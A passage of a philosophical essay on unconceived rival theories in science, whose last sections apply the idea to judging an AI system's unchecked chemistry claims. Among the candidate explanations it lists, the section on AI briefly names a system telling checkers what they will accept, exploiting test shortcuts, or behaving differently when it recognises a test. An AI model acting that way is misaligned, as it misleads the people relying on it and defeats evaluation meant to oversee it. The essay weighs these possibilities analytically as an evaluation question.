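Physics provides stronger theories to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sequence from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern mechanics, and in each case the evidence for the earlier theory also supported the later one. Aristotle held that a falling stone moves toward its natural place at the centre of the universe. Descartes thought a whirlpool of fine matter pushes it down, Newton thought the Earth attracts it, and Einstein thought it follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. The stone's fall fits all four theories. Stanford's book also lists similar sequences in other sciences, including theories of combustion, heat and disease, but does not study them in the same detail.

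Magnus doubts that a later theory was as well supported by the old evidence as the theory it replaced just because it fits that evidence. In 1785, physicists had observed only objects that move slowly compared with light. Even for a planet travelling at 30 kilometres a second, Newton's mechanics and special relativity differ about the passage of time by only about one part in 200 million, too little for any observation then possible to detect. But if someone in 1785 had proposed that clocks slow down when they move, the idea would have been a fantasy by the standards of the time, and physicists would have been right to ignore it. Magnus concludes that whether an alternative is serious depends on what people know when they consider it, so Stanford cannot show that a theory was a serious rival in 1785 by pointing out that physicists accepted it in the twentieth century.

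The example of massive gravity avoids this difficulty. Pitts (2016), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, argues that philosophers and specialists in general relativity overlooked this rival to Einstein's theory for decades. If gravity has a particle, as light has the photon, general relativity corresponds to a particle with no mass. In massive gravity the particle, called the graviton, has a very small one, and gravity fades a little faster with distance. In the simplest case the gravitational potential, the quantity from which physicists calculate the force, is proportional to

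e^(−mr) / r

where r is the distance from the attracting body and m depends on the mass of the graviton. If m is zero, this is Newton's formula. If 1/m is a million times the width of the solar system, the extra factor changes the potential by at most one part in a million anywhere inside it. Whatever precision astronomers reach, a smaller m will escape them. One would therefore expect the evidence for a theory with massless gravitons to support a whole family of theories with very light ones.

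Physicists had the necessary ideas early. In the 1890s Hugo von Seeliger and Carl Neumann made this modification to Newton's law, and Seeliger pointed out that nothing supported the further hypothesis that the law was exact. Einstein reinvented much of the idea in 1917 but made a mathematical mistake that, in Pitts's view, plausibly delayed a similar modification of general relativity. Particle physicists worked on massive gravitons from the late 1930s, but the people who wrote about space and time seldom read their work.

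Around 1972, massive gravity seemed to fail as a rival. Physicists found that one kind disagreed with observation however light the graviton was, and that the other was violently unstable because it allowed particles to appear out of nothing. From 2000 onwards, physicists revived an earlier argument that the disagreement with observation came from solving the equations only approximately. In late 2010, a separate theoretical breakthrough dealt with the instability, and massive gravity became a possible rival again.

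This is partly a stronger case for Stanford than heredity, because general relativity is precise and well tested and the people who overlooked its rival were modern professionals. But it is also partly weaker, because some physicists had thought of the rival, and its equations closely resemble Einstein's. The difference between the two theories still affects what we should believe about space. Massive gravity keeps the flat geometry of special relativity behind the curved geometry that clocks and rulers reveal. Around 1920 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that Einstein had made Kant's view of geometry untenable. According to Pitts, Kant's view remained viable until 1972 and may be viable again.

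### Theorists rather than theories

The *pessimistic induction*, an older argument from the history of science, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so the successful theories of the present probably will too. Realists can answer that present theories are much better. Quantum physics predicts some quantities to many decimal places, and pangenesis made no such predictions, so we can learn little about quantum physics from the failure of pangenesis.

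Stanford's argument is about the abilities of the people who devise theories. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, grants that the power and precision of some present theories might exempt them from comparison with their predecessors. He finds it much less plausible that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton or Darwin. The quality of a theory doesn't show that the people who chose it had thought of all the alternatives.

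Some good replies to the pessimistic induction therefore fail against the new induction. Lipton compared the development of science to natural selection, in which the elimination of unfit theories is a reason to expect the survivors to be fit. Magnus responds that scientists can only select a theory that someone has imagined, just as natural selection can only favour a mutation that has occurred. Alexander Bird replied to the pessimistic induction by pointing to important discoveries that nobody has overturned. A realist answering Stanford would instead need to list subjects on which scientists kept looking and never found a new possibility.

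Magnus also thinks the new induction explains the facts behind the old one. Past theories proved false because scientists had to choose among the theories they had, which did not include the true one. He suggests, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, that this is normal because scientists make progress by accepting a shared framework and working out its details, and they look for a new framework only when the old one stops working. If they waited until they had surveyed every possibility, they would never get anything done.

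### Using a theory without believing it

Stanford's doubts have limits. He accepts that eliminative inference is often reliable. A detective who knows that one of five people in a locked house committed the murder, and who clears four of them, may arrest the fifth. Unlike van Fraassen, Stanford does not draw the line between what we can observe and what we cannot. Konstantinou (2022) notes that on Stanford's view some unobservable things escape the problem. He does not doubt the existence of microscopic creatures, for example, or of prehistoric ones that nobody will ever see, because scientists can infer these by extending what they know about familiar creatures.

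Stanford's doubts extend to the claims that rocks consist of atoms, that humans and spiders share an ancestor, that genes exist, and that gravity bends the light of distant stars.

Stanford recommends that scientists keep using these theories as tools for predicting and controlling things, without believing their claims about the hidden parts of nature. This position is called *instrumentalism*. Engineers already treat Newton's physics this way when they use it to plan a spacecraft's flight, although they know that gravity is not the force Newton described. Stanford would treat theories with no known replacement the same way, because he expects that replacements will come.

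This advice is easiest to follow close to the cases where people have tested the tool. Engineers know when Newton's physics will be inaccurate because they can compare it with Einstein's. Someone using a theory whose replacement nobody has yet imagined has no such comparison, but must still decide how far beyond the tested cases to rely on it. The chemists in the first section could treat the AI system as an instrument and stop worrying about whether it knows chemistry, but they would still have to decide whether to empty the warehouses.

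### Whether scientists have improved

Michael Devitt, whom Muntean quotes, argues that scientists have become steadily better at learning about the unobservable world over recent centuries because technology has helped them improve their methods. He holds that this makes today's theories more successful, and that we should not judge today's scientists by the failures of Darwin's time. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that the scientific community has improved, even if no individual is more imaginative than Darwin, because there are now far more scientists and they exchange ideas much faster. Stanford's evidence is mainly about what Darwin, Galton and Weismann each failed to think of, but a large community may find ideas that each member alone would probably miss.

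Stanford replies that scientists escape the problem only if they have become so much better at conceiving of theories that they now exhaust the serious possibilities, or come close. He then argues that they have become worse at finding radically new theories, for three historical reasons.

Science became a profession in the middle of the nineteenth century. Before that, most researchers had private money or a patron and could pursue an eccentric idea without anyone's approval. Professional scientists depended for their living on their colleagues' opinion of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through proposals that other experts review, so a scientist now has to persuade people steeped in the accepted theory before starting. Very large projects also became more common, and in these junior researchers spend years on a senior scientist's programme.

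Stanford cites evidence for this. At the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, the median age at which PhD holders first led their own grant-funded project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. In a survey of applicants to the National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund risky exploratory work. In an experiment by Resch and colleagues, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments higher than invented studies of unorthodox treatments with equally strong evidence. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber, a particle detector.

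This is good evidence that funding bodies dislike risk, but much weaker evidence that people think of fewer new theories than they did in 1850, which nobody has measured. The age figures cover about twenty years of American medical research, and the gentlemen amateurs were a tiny group from one social class. Thinking of a theory also takes less funding than testing it. A physicist with a safe grant can work on a strange idea in the evenings, although, as Stanford says, it matters if scientists have to fit new ideas around their funded work. He admits that these changes are hard to weigh against the advantages of a larger and more varied community, and that today's scientists are almost certainly better at testing theories.

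Better instruments can help scientists think of new theories as well as test them. Nobody could have proposed that chromosomes carry heredity before microscopists had seen chromosomes. So Devitt is probably right that scientists now think of more of the possibilities, but he would need a further argument to show that they think of nearly all of them. Faster communication also has a drawback. Stanford cites work by Kevin Zollman showing, in idealised models, that communities whose members share information more freely agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the wrong theory, because they drop alternatives too quickly.

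### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

Three theories of heredity from a period of about twenty-five years are a small sample for a conclusion about all of fundamental science. In a 2015 paper with "Same Old Cherry-picking" in its title, Moti Mizrahi objected that Stanford had also selected cases that suited him and ignored evidence against his view. A study of how often accepted theories have unconceived rivals should sample accepted theories at random and track what happened to them, but Stanford began with theories that biologists had since replaced.

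Ruhmkorff also objects that Stanford's three cases are theories about the same thing. If Darwin, Galton and Weismann gave incompatible accounts of heredity, at least two of them had to be wrong. He thinks the three cases together provide about as much evidence as one.

Stanford can point out that he chose biology because he expected it to be unfavourable to his argument, and that his longer list covers many other sciences. This answers the charge that he picked the easiest examples. It does less to answer the charge about sampling, since the longer list also consists of theories that scientists gave up. Since the seventeenth century, anatomists have believed that the heart pumps blood round the body, and a fair sample would have to include theories like this.

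A fair sample is hard to draw, however. Neither side can classify today's accepted theories, because Stanford can't name their unconceived rivals and a realist can't assume there are none when that is the point in dispute. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are when you can sometimes confirm that a tiger is present but never that one is absent. Every case on record would then be one with a tiger, even if tigers were rare.

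### Which theories the argument reaches

Magnus accepts that unconceived alternatives are a real problem but thinks Stanford applies it too widely. By its own logic, the argument casts doubt on a theory only if scientists accepted it by eliminative inference and had no good reason to think their list of alternatives was complete. Both conditions need checking for each theory. Stanford says that his scepticism is limited and may vary in force between fields, but a few sentences later he says that it threatens virtually all fundamental theories about remote parts of nature.

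Some items on Stanford's list of doubtful claims don't seem to belong there. Astronomers have seen the Sun bend starlight during eclipses. Because the Sun is a typical star, they infer that other stars bend light too, which is the same kind of inference Stanford allows for prehistoric creatures. The shared ancestor of humans and spiders is a less clear case, but it was also a prehistoric creature. And even if Darwin, Galton and Weismann relied on bad eliminative inferences, biologists today may have different and better reasons for believing in genes. Magnus is more willing to doubt dark energy and gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, but he thinks Stanford still has to argue for doubting each one.

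Magnus's narrower version of the problem is more convincing than the broad one Stanford defended in a 2009 paper. Stanford could say that almost any route to a theory about remote things involves ruling something out. The inference about starlight, for instance, assumes that nothing else near the Sun is bending it. But if every assumption counts as an elimination, the problem also threatens the detective's inference about the locked house, which Stanford wants to keep. On Magnus's version, nobody can tell from the general argument alone whether to believe a particular theory. They have to look at how people arrived at it and why they thought their list of alternatives was complete.

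### How many rivals are left to find

Ruhmkorff points out that even if Stanford is right that individual scientists are bad at thinking of serious rivals to current theories, it doesn't follow that any remain to be thought of. Similarly, being bad at spotting tigers is no reason to think there is a tiger in the room.

Suppose a subject allows exactly four serious theories, and scientists think of them one at a time, accepting each until they find evidence against it. Each of the first three had an unconceived rival when scientists accepted it, so a historian who studied those three would find failure in every case. But when scientists accept the fourth, no rivals are left, and it is true. A subject that allows four hundred serious theories would have the same history after three replacements, but 396 theories would still be unconceived. We can't tell from Stanford's record of failures which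 subject we are in. If there are few serious theories, past failures are even encouraging, because each one leaves fewer false theories to accept.

Stanford answers that the possibilities seem to have no definite boundary. Nobody can list all possible theories of heredity and cross them off, so we can have little confidence that a finite search will exhaust them. He may be right, but this argument rests on what theories are like, and the historical cases do little to support it. Ruhmkorff notes that other philosophers think the number of plausible theories is limited, because a plausible theory must fit everything else that scientists have good reason to believe.

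A scientist might still worry that they cannot tell whether the search is finished. Ruhmkorff replies that you would not distrust an investor who had managed 999 portfolios well and ruined one merely because yours might be the next to fail. Trust should depend on how often the process fails, but nobody knows how often a community of scientists fails in its search for rivals. Stanford has said that the bare possibility of rivals should not make anyone doubt a theory, so he needs evidence that they are likely. Ruhmkorff concedes that realists who fully believe a theory because its rivals have failed also need some reason to think that no serious rival is missing. Finnur Dellsén has argued that a long, unsuccessful search for rivals can supply such a reason.

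### Missed rivals and progress

Godfrey-Smith's 2008 reply to Stanford is titled "Recurrent Transient Underdetermination and the Glass Half Full". The glass is half full because somebody later thought of each rival theory missed in Stanford's history, and scientists then found evidence that favoured it. Biologists, for example, took only a few decades to get from gemmules to chromosomes. On this reading, missing rivals is a normal part of scientific progress, and each generation can be nearer the truth than the last even though none had a complete list of possible theories.

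Stanford usually answers claims of progress by arguing that they depend on hindsight. We can now say that Galton was right about the common cause and wrong about germs turning into organs, but Galton could not. If realists can identify the true parts of a theory only after it has been replaced, they can't say which parts of present theories to believe. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, replies that we can identify in advance the parts that deserve belief, such as the negative charge of the electron, because they describe properties that experimenters know how to manipulate in detail.

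Progress is a comparison between theories, but someone relying on a theory needs to know whether it is right about the case in front of them. Newton's physics was a great advance on Descartes's vortex theory, and it was right about almost everything that anyone in 1800 could check. But a physicist of that time who used it to calculate the energy needed to accelerate a particle to the speed of light would have got a finite answer, when in fact no amount of energy is enough.

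## When failing to find a rival is evidence that there is none

If you search a coat pocket for your keys and find nothing, you can be sure they are not there, because the search would have turned them up if they were. But if you only glance around an untidy house and don't see them, they could still be almost anywhere in it.

In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén applies this reasoning to scientific theories. Suppose scientists have looked for a serious rival to an accepted theory, meaning one that the present evidence supports equally well, and have found none. Dellsén gives a formula for how confident they can be that no such rival exists. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

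### Dellsén's formula

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the theory has no such rival. Let s be the *sensitivity of the search*, the probability that it would find a rival if one existed. A search can come up empty in two ways:

- There is no rival. This has probability p, and the search is then certain to find nothing, because nobody can find what does not exist.
- There is a rival, but the search misses it. The probability of a rival is 1 − p and the probability of missing it is 1 − s, so the probability of both is (1 − s)(1 − p).

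The sum of these is the total probability of an empty search. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that there is no rival, given that the search found none, is the share of this total that comes from the case without a rival:

p / (p + (1 − s)(1 − p))

Dividing the top and bottom by p gives the formula as Dellsén writes it:

1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1))

In his example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9. Out of 100 theories, then, 20 have no rival and 80 have one. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds rivals to 72 of the 80 and misses the other 8. That leaves 28 theories with no known rival, 20 of which really have none. So when the search finds no rival to a theory, the probability that there is none rises from 20% to 71%.

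If the sensitivity is only 0.3, the scientists miss 56 rivals, and the probability that a theory with no known rival really has none is 20 in 76, or 26%. If it is 0.1, the probability is 20 in 92, or 22%. The probability was 20% before anyone looked, so the scientists have learned almost nothing from these weak searches. Raising it to 95% would require a sensitivity of nearly 0.99.

The formula gives the probability that a theory has no equally supported rival, which is not quite the probability that the theory is true. The true theory might be a rival with less support so far.

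Realists often argue that p is high for successful theories, because a theory with a lot of evidence for it is unlikely to have an equally good rival. Dellsén thinks they may be right, but he doesn't rely on this claim because their opponents deny it. His example shows that a realist can concede that p is low and still reach a favourable answer if s is high enough.

### Four signs of a sensitive search

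For most theories, nobody can measure s directly, because that would require knowing which rivals the search missed. Dellsén therefore proposes four signs that a search is sensitive.

How strongly a failure to find rivals suggests that there are none depends partly on the subject. Rivals are harder to think of when the theories are very complicated or far from everyday ideas. If people naturally picture the world in roughly Newtonian terms, they will be worse at inventing theories of subatomic particles than theories of falling stones.

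Another factor is scientists' willingness to consider rivals. Kuhn thought that scientists who depend on a theory in their daily work have little reason to look for a replacement. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that openness to new approaches was part of the ethic of science. Dellsén sides with Merton but allows, for the sake of argument, that scientists may be quite dogmatic.

The size and skill of the community matter because more people, with better training and more background knowledge, are more likely to think of a rival. The last sign is how long the theory has been in use. Scientists who have used a theory for a century have had more chances to find an alternative than those who have used it for ten years.

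Dellsén uses the signs only to judge that one search was more sensitive than another, and gives no rule for combining them into a number. He thinks this comparison is enough to weaken Stanford's inference from past failures to present ones. If it rained on each of the last three days, you might expect rain today, but not if your barometer has risen sharply since yesterday. Similarly, theories that survived a poor search are a bad guide to theories that have survived a good one.

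Dellsén compares two theories of light. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that light is a wave in a material medium, the ether. Dellsén dates the first rival account of the medium, by James Clerk Maxwell, to 1855, when physicists had considered Fresnel's theory for less than forty years. They have considered the photon theory since 1905, and there are now far more physicists. The number of physics articles has doubled about every 10 to 15 years. Both theories concern the same subject, and Dellsén sees no reason to think that physicists have become more dogmatic.

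The history of heredity research is similar. Darwin, Galton and Weismann all worked within about three decades, when a branch of biology often had only one specialist. Britain had no genetics society until 1919, and the United States had none until 1931. Biologists have accepted some version of Mendel's genetics for at least a century. Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, also argues that the failures of past scientists do not carry over to present ones, because present scientists use different methods.

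Stanford can answer that a search may have become more sensitive and still not be very sensitive. Dellsén is right that any increase in s weakens the new induction to some extent, but raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the result in his example only from 22% to 26%. A realist needs some reason to think that s is high, and a comparison with the nineteenth century does not provide one.

Stanford can also question the individual signs. Dellsén cites a survey in which about 90% of scientists agreed that scientists should consider new theories, even ones that contradict their own work. But the survey measures what scientists approve of, and Stanford's evidence about cautious funding bodies suggests that they may behave differently. A bigger community also doesn't always search much better, because its members learn from the same textbooks. If each of 1,000 physicists independently had a 1% chance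 of thinking of a certain rival, at least one almost certainly would. But if there is an even chance that the rival depends on an idea that their shared training keeps from all of them, s cannot exceed 0.5 however many physicists there are, and the result in Dellsén's example cannot exceed 33%.

Newtonian mechanics seems to be a counterexample, since a fairly large community accepted it for about two centuries before Einstein replaced it. Dellsén replies that a sensitive search will sometimes miss a rival, but that such cases are rare. He says that one Catholic Swede does not refute the claim that most Swedes are Protestant. But few theories have been tested as long and as thoroughly as Newton's, so one failure among them matters more than one Catholic among millions of Swedes.

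Dellsén's argument is convincing for heredity, where the difference between Darwin's handful of colleagues and modern genetics is enormous. It is less convincing for gravity, because many of the skilled specialists who studied general relativity for decades still overlooked massive gravity.

### The No Alternatives Argument

String theory holds that the elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Testing it directly would take energies far beyond those of any existing particle collider. Many physicists trust it despite having little other evidence, partly because they have searched for another way to describe gravity and the other forces together and found none.

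In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that failing to find a rival to a theory can raise the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They count two theories as the same if both make the same predictions or if they differ only in the value of some constant. This excludes most of the rivals that philosophers can generate mechanically.

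Their proof has five assumptions:

1. If you already knew how many alternatives a theory has, learning that scientists had found none would not change your opinion of the theory.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for scientists.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes an empty search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists' present theory is adequate.
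5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both an empty search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

An empty search is then evidence that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, the scientists' theory is more likely to be an adequate one. The algebra is short. Let yᵢ be the probability that there are exactly i alternatives. Let tᵢ be the probability that the theory is adequate if so, and fᵢ the probability that scientists find none if so, averaged over how hard the problem might be. Write T for "the theory is adequate" and F for "scientists have found no alternative". Then

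P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different numbers i and k. Both t and f can only fall or stay level as the number of alternatives grows, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. By assumption 5, at least one term is positive. The left side is therefore positive, which means that F raises the probability of T.

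Dawid and his co-authors extend the theorem to allow for a sceptic's claim that every theory has infinitely many alternatives. The theorem still holds for anyone who is not completely certain that the number is infinite. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need assumption 2.

The theorem guarantees that the support is greater than zero, but not that it is large enough to matter. Suppose physicists think it equally likely that a theory has few alternatives or many. If there are few, the theory has a 50% chance of being adequate, and if there are many, a 10% chance, so its overall probability is 30%. Suppose also that the problem is so hard that they would find no alternative 90% of the time if there were few and 80% of the time if there were many. Their failure to find one then raises the theory's probability from 30% to 31%. If they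 would have found none only 10% of the time when there were many, their failure would raise it to 46%. The difference comes from the sensitivity of the search, as it did in Dellsén's formula.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may have failed to find a rival because the problem is too hard for them rather than because there is none, and that their failure may support the first explanation more than it supports the theory. Tushar Menon went further in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019). According to Wolf's *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Menon argued that the support is more than negligible only if scientists start from implausibly tuned probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary starting probabilities are reasonable in a successful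 field of research.

That makes the field's past success an essential part of the argument. Dawid's favourable example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that no other general principle could account for their data, and in 2012 they found the Higgs particle. If theories of a certain kind keep making correct predictions, that suggests such theories have few alternatives, and physicists can assume this when they assess the next one. Dawid also gives weight to cases where a theory explains something it wasn't designed to explain. According to Wolf, supporters of this approach want at least two of these three considerations before they count the support as significant, because many past theories were once the only ones available and turned out to be wrong.

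Physicists do not even agree that the search for a rival to string theory has failed. Wolf quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a different approach called loop quantum gravity and points out that its supporters also consider it "the only game in town", given their own assumptions. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) stresses that he has never claimed that such arguments can establish a theory conclusively. Philosophers use "confirm" for any increase in probability, whereas physicists often use it to mean that a theory is beyond reasonable doubt.

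### How much weight to give the catch-all

The obvious way to set Dellsén's p and the probabilities in Dawid's theorem is to reserve some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. This is the probability of the catch-all hypothesis, that every explanation listed so far is false. To update it on new evidence, you need to know how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. That likelihood is an average over all the explanations nobody has thought of, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate it. The chemists, for instance, would have to say how likely a perfect score is if none of their explanations of it is right.

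*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how much depends on this number. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it does not. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she began by treating the two as equally likely, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

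Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. In that case all five tests were bound to be positive, so the evidence favours this explanation over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1. If she gives all three hypotheses equal starting probabilities, the probability of a careless kitchen falls to about 0.03%. Her earlier arithmetic was correct, but she was nearly certain because her list of hypotheses was incomplete.

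Suppose she had been more cautious and set aside 1% for the catch-all from the start. If five positive tests had a 50% chance under the catch-all, its probability after the tests would be 97%. If they had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be less than 0.01%. She had no way to know which chance to use until she thought of the strips.

Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should include the catch-all in their reasoning, to stay open-minded, but should not assign it a probability. In 1990, Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only the theories on the list. The ratio between the probabilities of two listed theories depends only on how probable each was to begin with and how well each predicted the evidence, so the calculation doesn't need the catch-all. The inspector can work out that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one without considering other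 explanations. But she could have calculated this before she thought of the strips, even though both hypotheses were probably false.

In 1992, John Earman discussed what should happen to probabilities when someone thinks of a new theory. He considered "shaving off" some of the catch-all's probability and giving it to the new theory, which leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged. He was not satisfied with this. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5%, the second 2.5% and the third 1.25%, so theories start with lower probabilities merely because people thought of them later. He also doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution, after which scientists may want to reconsider all their probabilities.

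Wenmackers and Romeijn combine parts of these proposals. In ordinary periods, the inspector reasons only on the supposition that the truth is on her list, and says nothing about the catch-all. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she brings the catch-all back as an unknown quantity, takes the new hypothesis out of it, and decides what probability that hypothesis should have had before the tests. She then updates that probability using the old test results. The ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. Because the catch-all never has a definite probability, new hypotheses cannot use it up, and the contaminated-strips hypothesis need not start at a disadvantage.

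The drawback, which they accept, is that all her conclusions are conditional on the truth being on her list. She cannot say how probable that is. The method is good for ranking hypotheses and for explaining how an old result can support a new hypothesis, but someone deciding whether to close the restaurant also needs to know how probable it is that the list includes the truth.

Leaving out the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has stated, can matter a great deal. Ruhmkorff shows in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that if the catch-all is as probable as the best theory, we can be at most about 50% confident in that theory. Suppose each has a probability of 30%, and two other theories have 20% each. If experiments eliminate those two but provide no evidence about the catch-all, the best theory rises to 50% and can go no higher. Ruhmkorff adds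 that it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has stated.

People cannot say how likely an experimental result would be under theories they have not imagined, but they may be able to estimate how likely a search was to miss a serious rival, because that depends largely on who was looking, how hard and for how long. Dellsén's approach can therefore reduce the catch-all's probability where experiments on the subject itself cannot, but only as far as the estimate of s is reliable.

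Ruhmkorff thinks this kind of evidence may take generations to accumulate. It might consist of theories staying stable for a long time while scientists are funded and encouraged to try hard to replace them. He compares scientists to masons who begin a cathedral knowing they will not live to see it finished. He tentatively suggests that, until the evidence is in, scientists may reasonably differ in how optimistic they are about their theories. That seems acceptable for research, where optimists and pessimists can pursue their own projects, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to act on a theory now.

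### Testing a theory against its whole negation

Scientists would not need a list of a theory's rivals if they could test the theory against everything that contradicts it. Roush (2005), in *Tracking Truth*, and Stanford agree that the greatest challenge to scientific realism is our inability to consider every serious alternative to a theory, but they disagree about how often this is a problem. Roush argues for judging theories case by case and suggests that scientists overcame the problem for atoms.

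The evidence came from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. In 1905 Einstein worked out how the grains should move if molecules were striking them at random from all sides. On average, a grain should get only twice as far from its starting point in four times the time. A few years later the physicist Jean Perrin tracked grains of resin under a microscope and found that they moved as Einstein had predicted. Perrin used their movements to calculate how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains, and other methods gave similar numbers.

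Part of this evidence tests a claim against its whole negation. The grains either move at random or they don't, and most kinds of non-random movement would leave a visible pattern in the tracks. The atomic hypothesis is the further claim that molecules cause the random movement. The alternative, that something else causes it, is a catch-all, and its predictions depend on what the other cause is.

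Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, rejects the suggestion that atoms are an exception. He argues that the historical evidence he had already collected undermines Roush's strategy, and that the strategy usually won't, and may never, let scientists list and test every possibility when they work on fundamental theories.

A case from *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* supports his doubts. Researchers on human origins could divide the possibilities into four: modern humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, both in Africa and elsewhere, or not at all. Together they covered every possibility, but they were too imprecise to test fairly. As genetic data accumulated, the debate turned to how much different populations of modern and archaic humans had interbred, and the theories that researchers ended up comparing were much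 more detailed than these four options.

Roush's view of the atomic case is more persuasive if the hypothesis is modest. The claim that matter consists of separate particles, in roughly the numbers Perrin calculated, has survived more than a century of physics, and scientists can now move single atoms on a surface. The agreement between different ways of counting the particles would be hard to explain if the particles did not exist. But many physicists of Perrin's time also believed that the particles obeyed Newton's laws, and the rival that replaced this belief, quantum mechanics, did not yet exist. Perrin's experiments could not have revealed the error, because quantum effects on objects the size of the grains he observed are far too small to see through a microscope.

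## What different explanations of an AI's success imply for its unchecked claims

Perrin's experiments could not reveal that molecules disobey Newton's laws. Similarly, the chemists can't use their 1,000 checked answers to distinguish between explanations that differ only about untested reactions, so they have to work out what each explanation implies for the gas and the catalyst.

The chemists' original list of explanations contained luck, memorised answers and honestly reported knowledge. AI researchers have added others. Training may have made the system good only at things someone could check. The system may predict what its checkers will accept, use a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

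### Knowledge honestly reported

If the source knows chemistry and reports what it knows, its unchecked claims should be right nearly as often as its checked ones. They may be right a little less often because it can be harder to work out what two compounds do over forty years than what they do in an afternoon.

The best evidence that AI systems can know things no human knew comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Every solution had to pass formal verification, in which a computer program checks each step of a proof. AI solved some of the problems without human help. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for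 Mathematical Research*, Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Luck can't explain a result like this, and neither can memory, because no proof had been published.

A proof that a program has verified is a checked claim. A benchmark that counts only verified solutions shows what a system can do, but not how often its claimed solutions are right. You would expect both results from a source that knows mathematics and reports what it knows, but also from one that is good only where a program can check its work.

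### Skill that stops where checking stops

Developers train many AI systems on questions with known answers. A program compares the system's answer with the correct one, and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. A system trained this way on laboratory results might get 1,000 laboratory questions right and do much worse on questions no laboratory could check. We can't infer how much worse from this explanation alone. The system would not be deceiving anyone, and its wrong answers might look just like its right ones.

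*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. It cites an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

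The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two results scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Those reviews never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

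Two papers is a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and developers have since released stronger models. It is also hard to know whether the lack of an easy check caused the failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though success was a measurable gain in performance. So the difficulty of inventing something new may explain part of the gap.

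Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and how the answers were scored. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, with a program marking the answers right or wrong, and another on open-ended conversation, with a second AI model rating the replies.

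| Training | Score on a mathematics test | How often an AI judge preferred its conversational replies to a comparison model's |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 72% | 4% |
| Mathematics, marked right or wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Conversation, rated for quality | 79% | 61% |

Training on checkable answers improved conversation, though much less than training on conversation did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions also won only 30% of its conversational comparisons, so more training of this kind didn't close the gap. These results support the view that a system will be best at what its developers could check, but not the stronger view that it will be good at nothing else.

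All this evidence is indirect for the chemists, because it concerns open-ended tasks such as conversation, where there is no single correct reply. The claim about the warehouses is unchecked, but it is as definite as any of the 1,000 test questions, because the gas will either form or not. The chemists will have to wait much longer to find out.

### The human simulator

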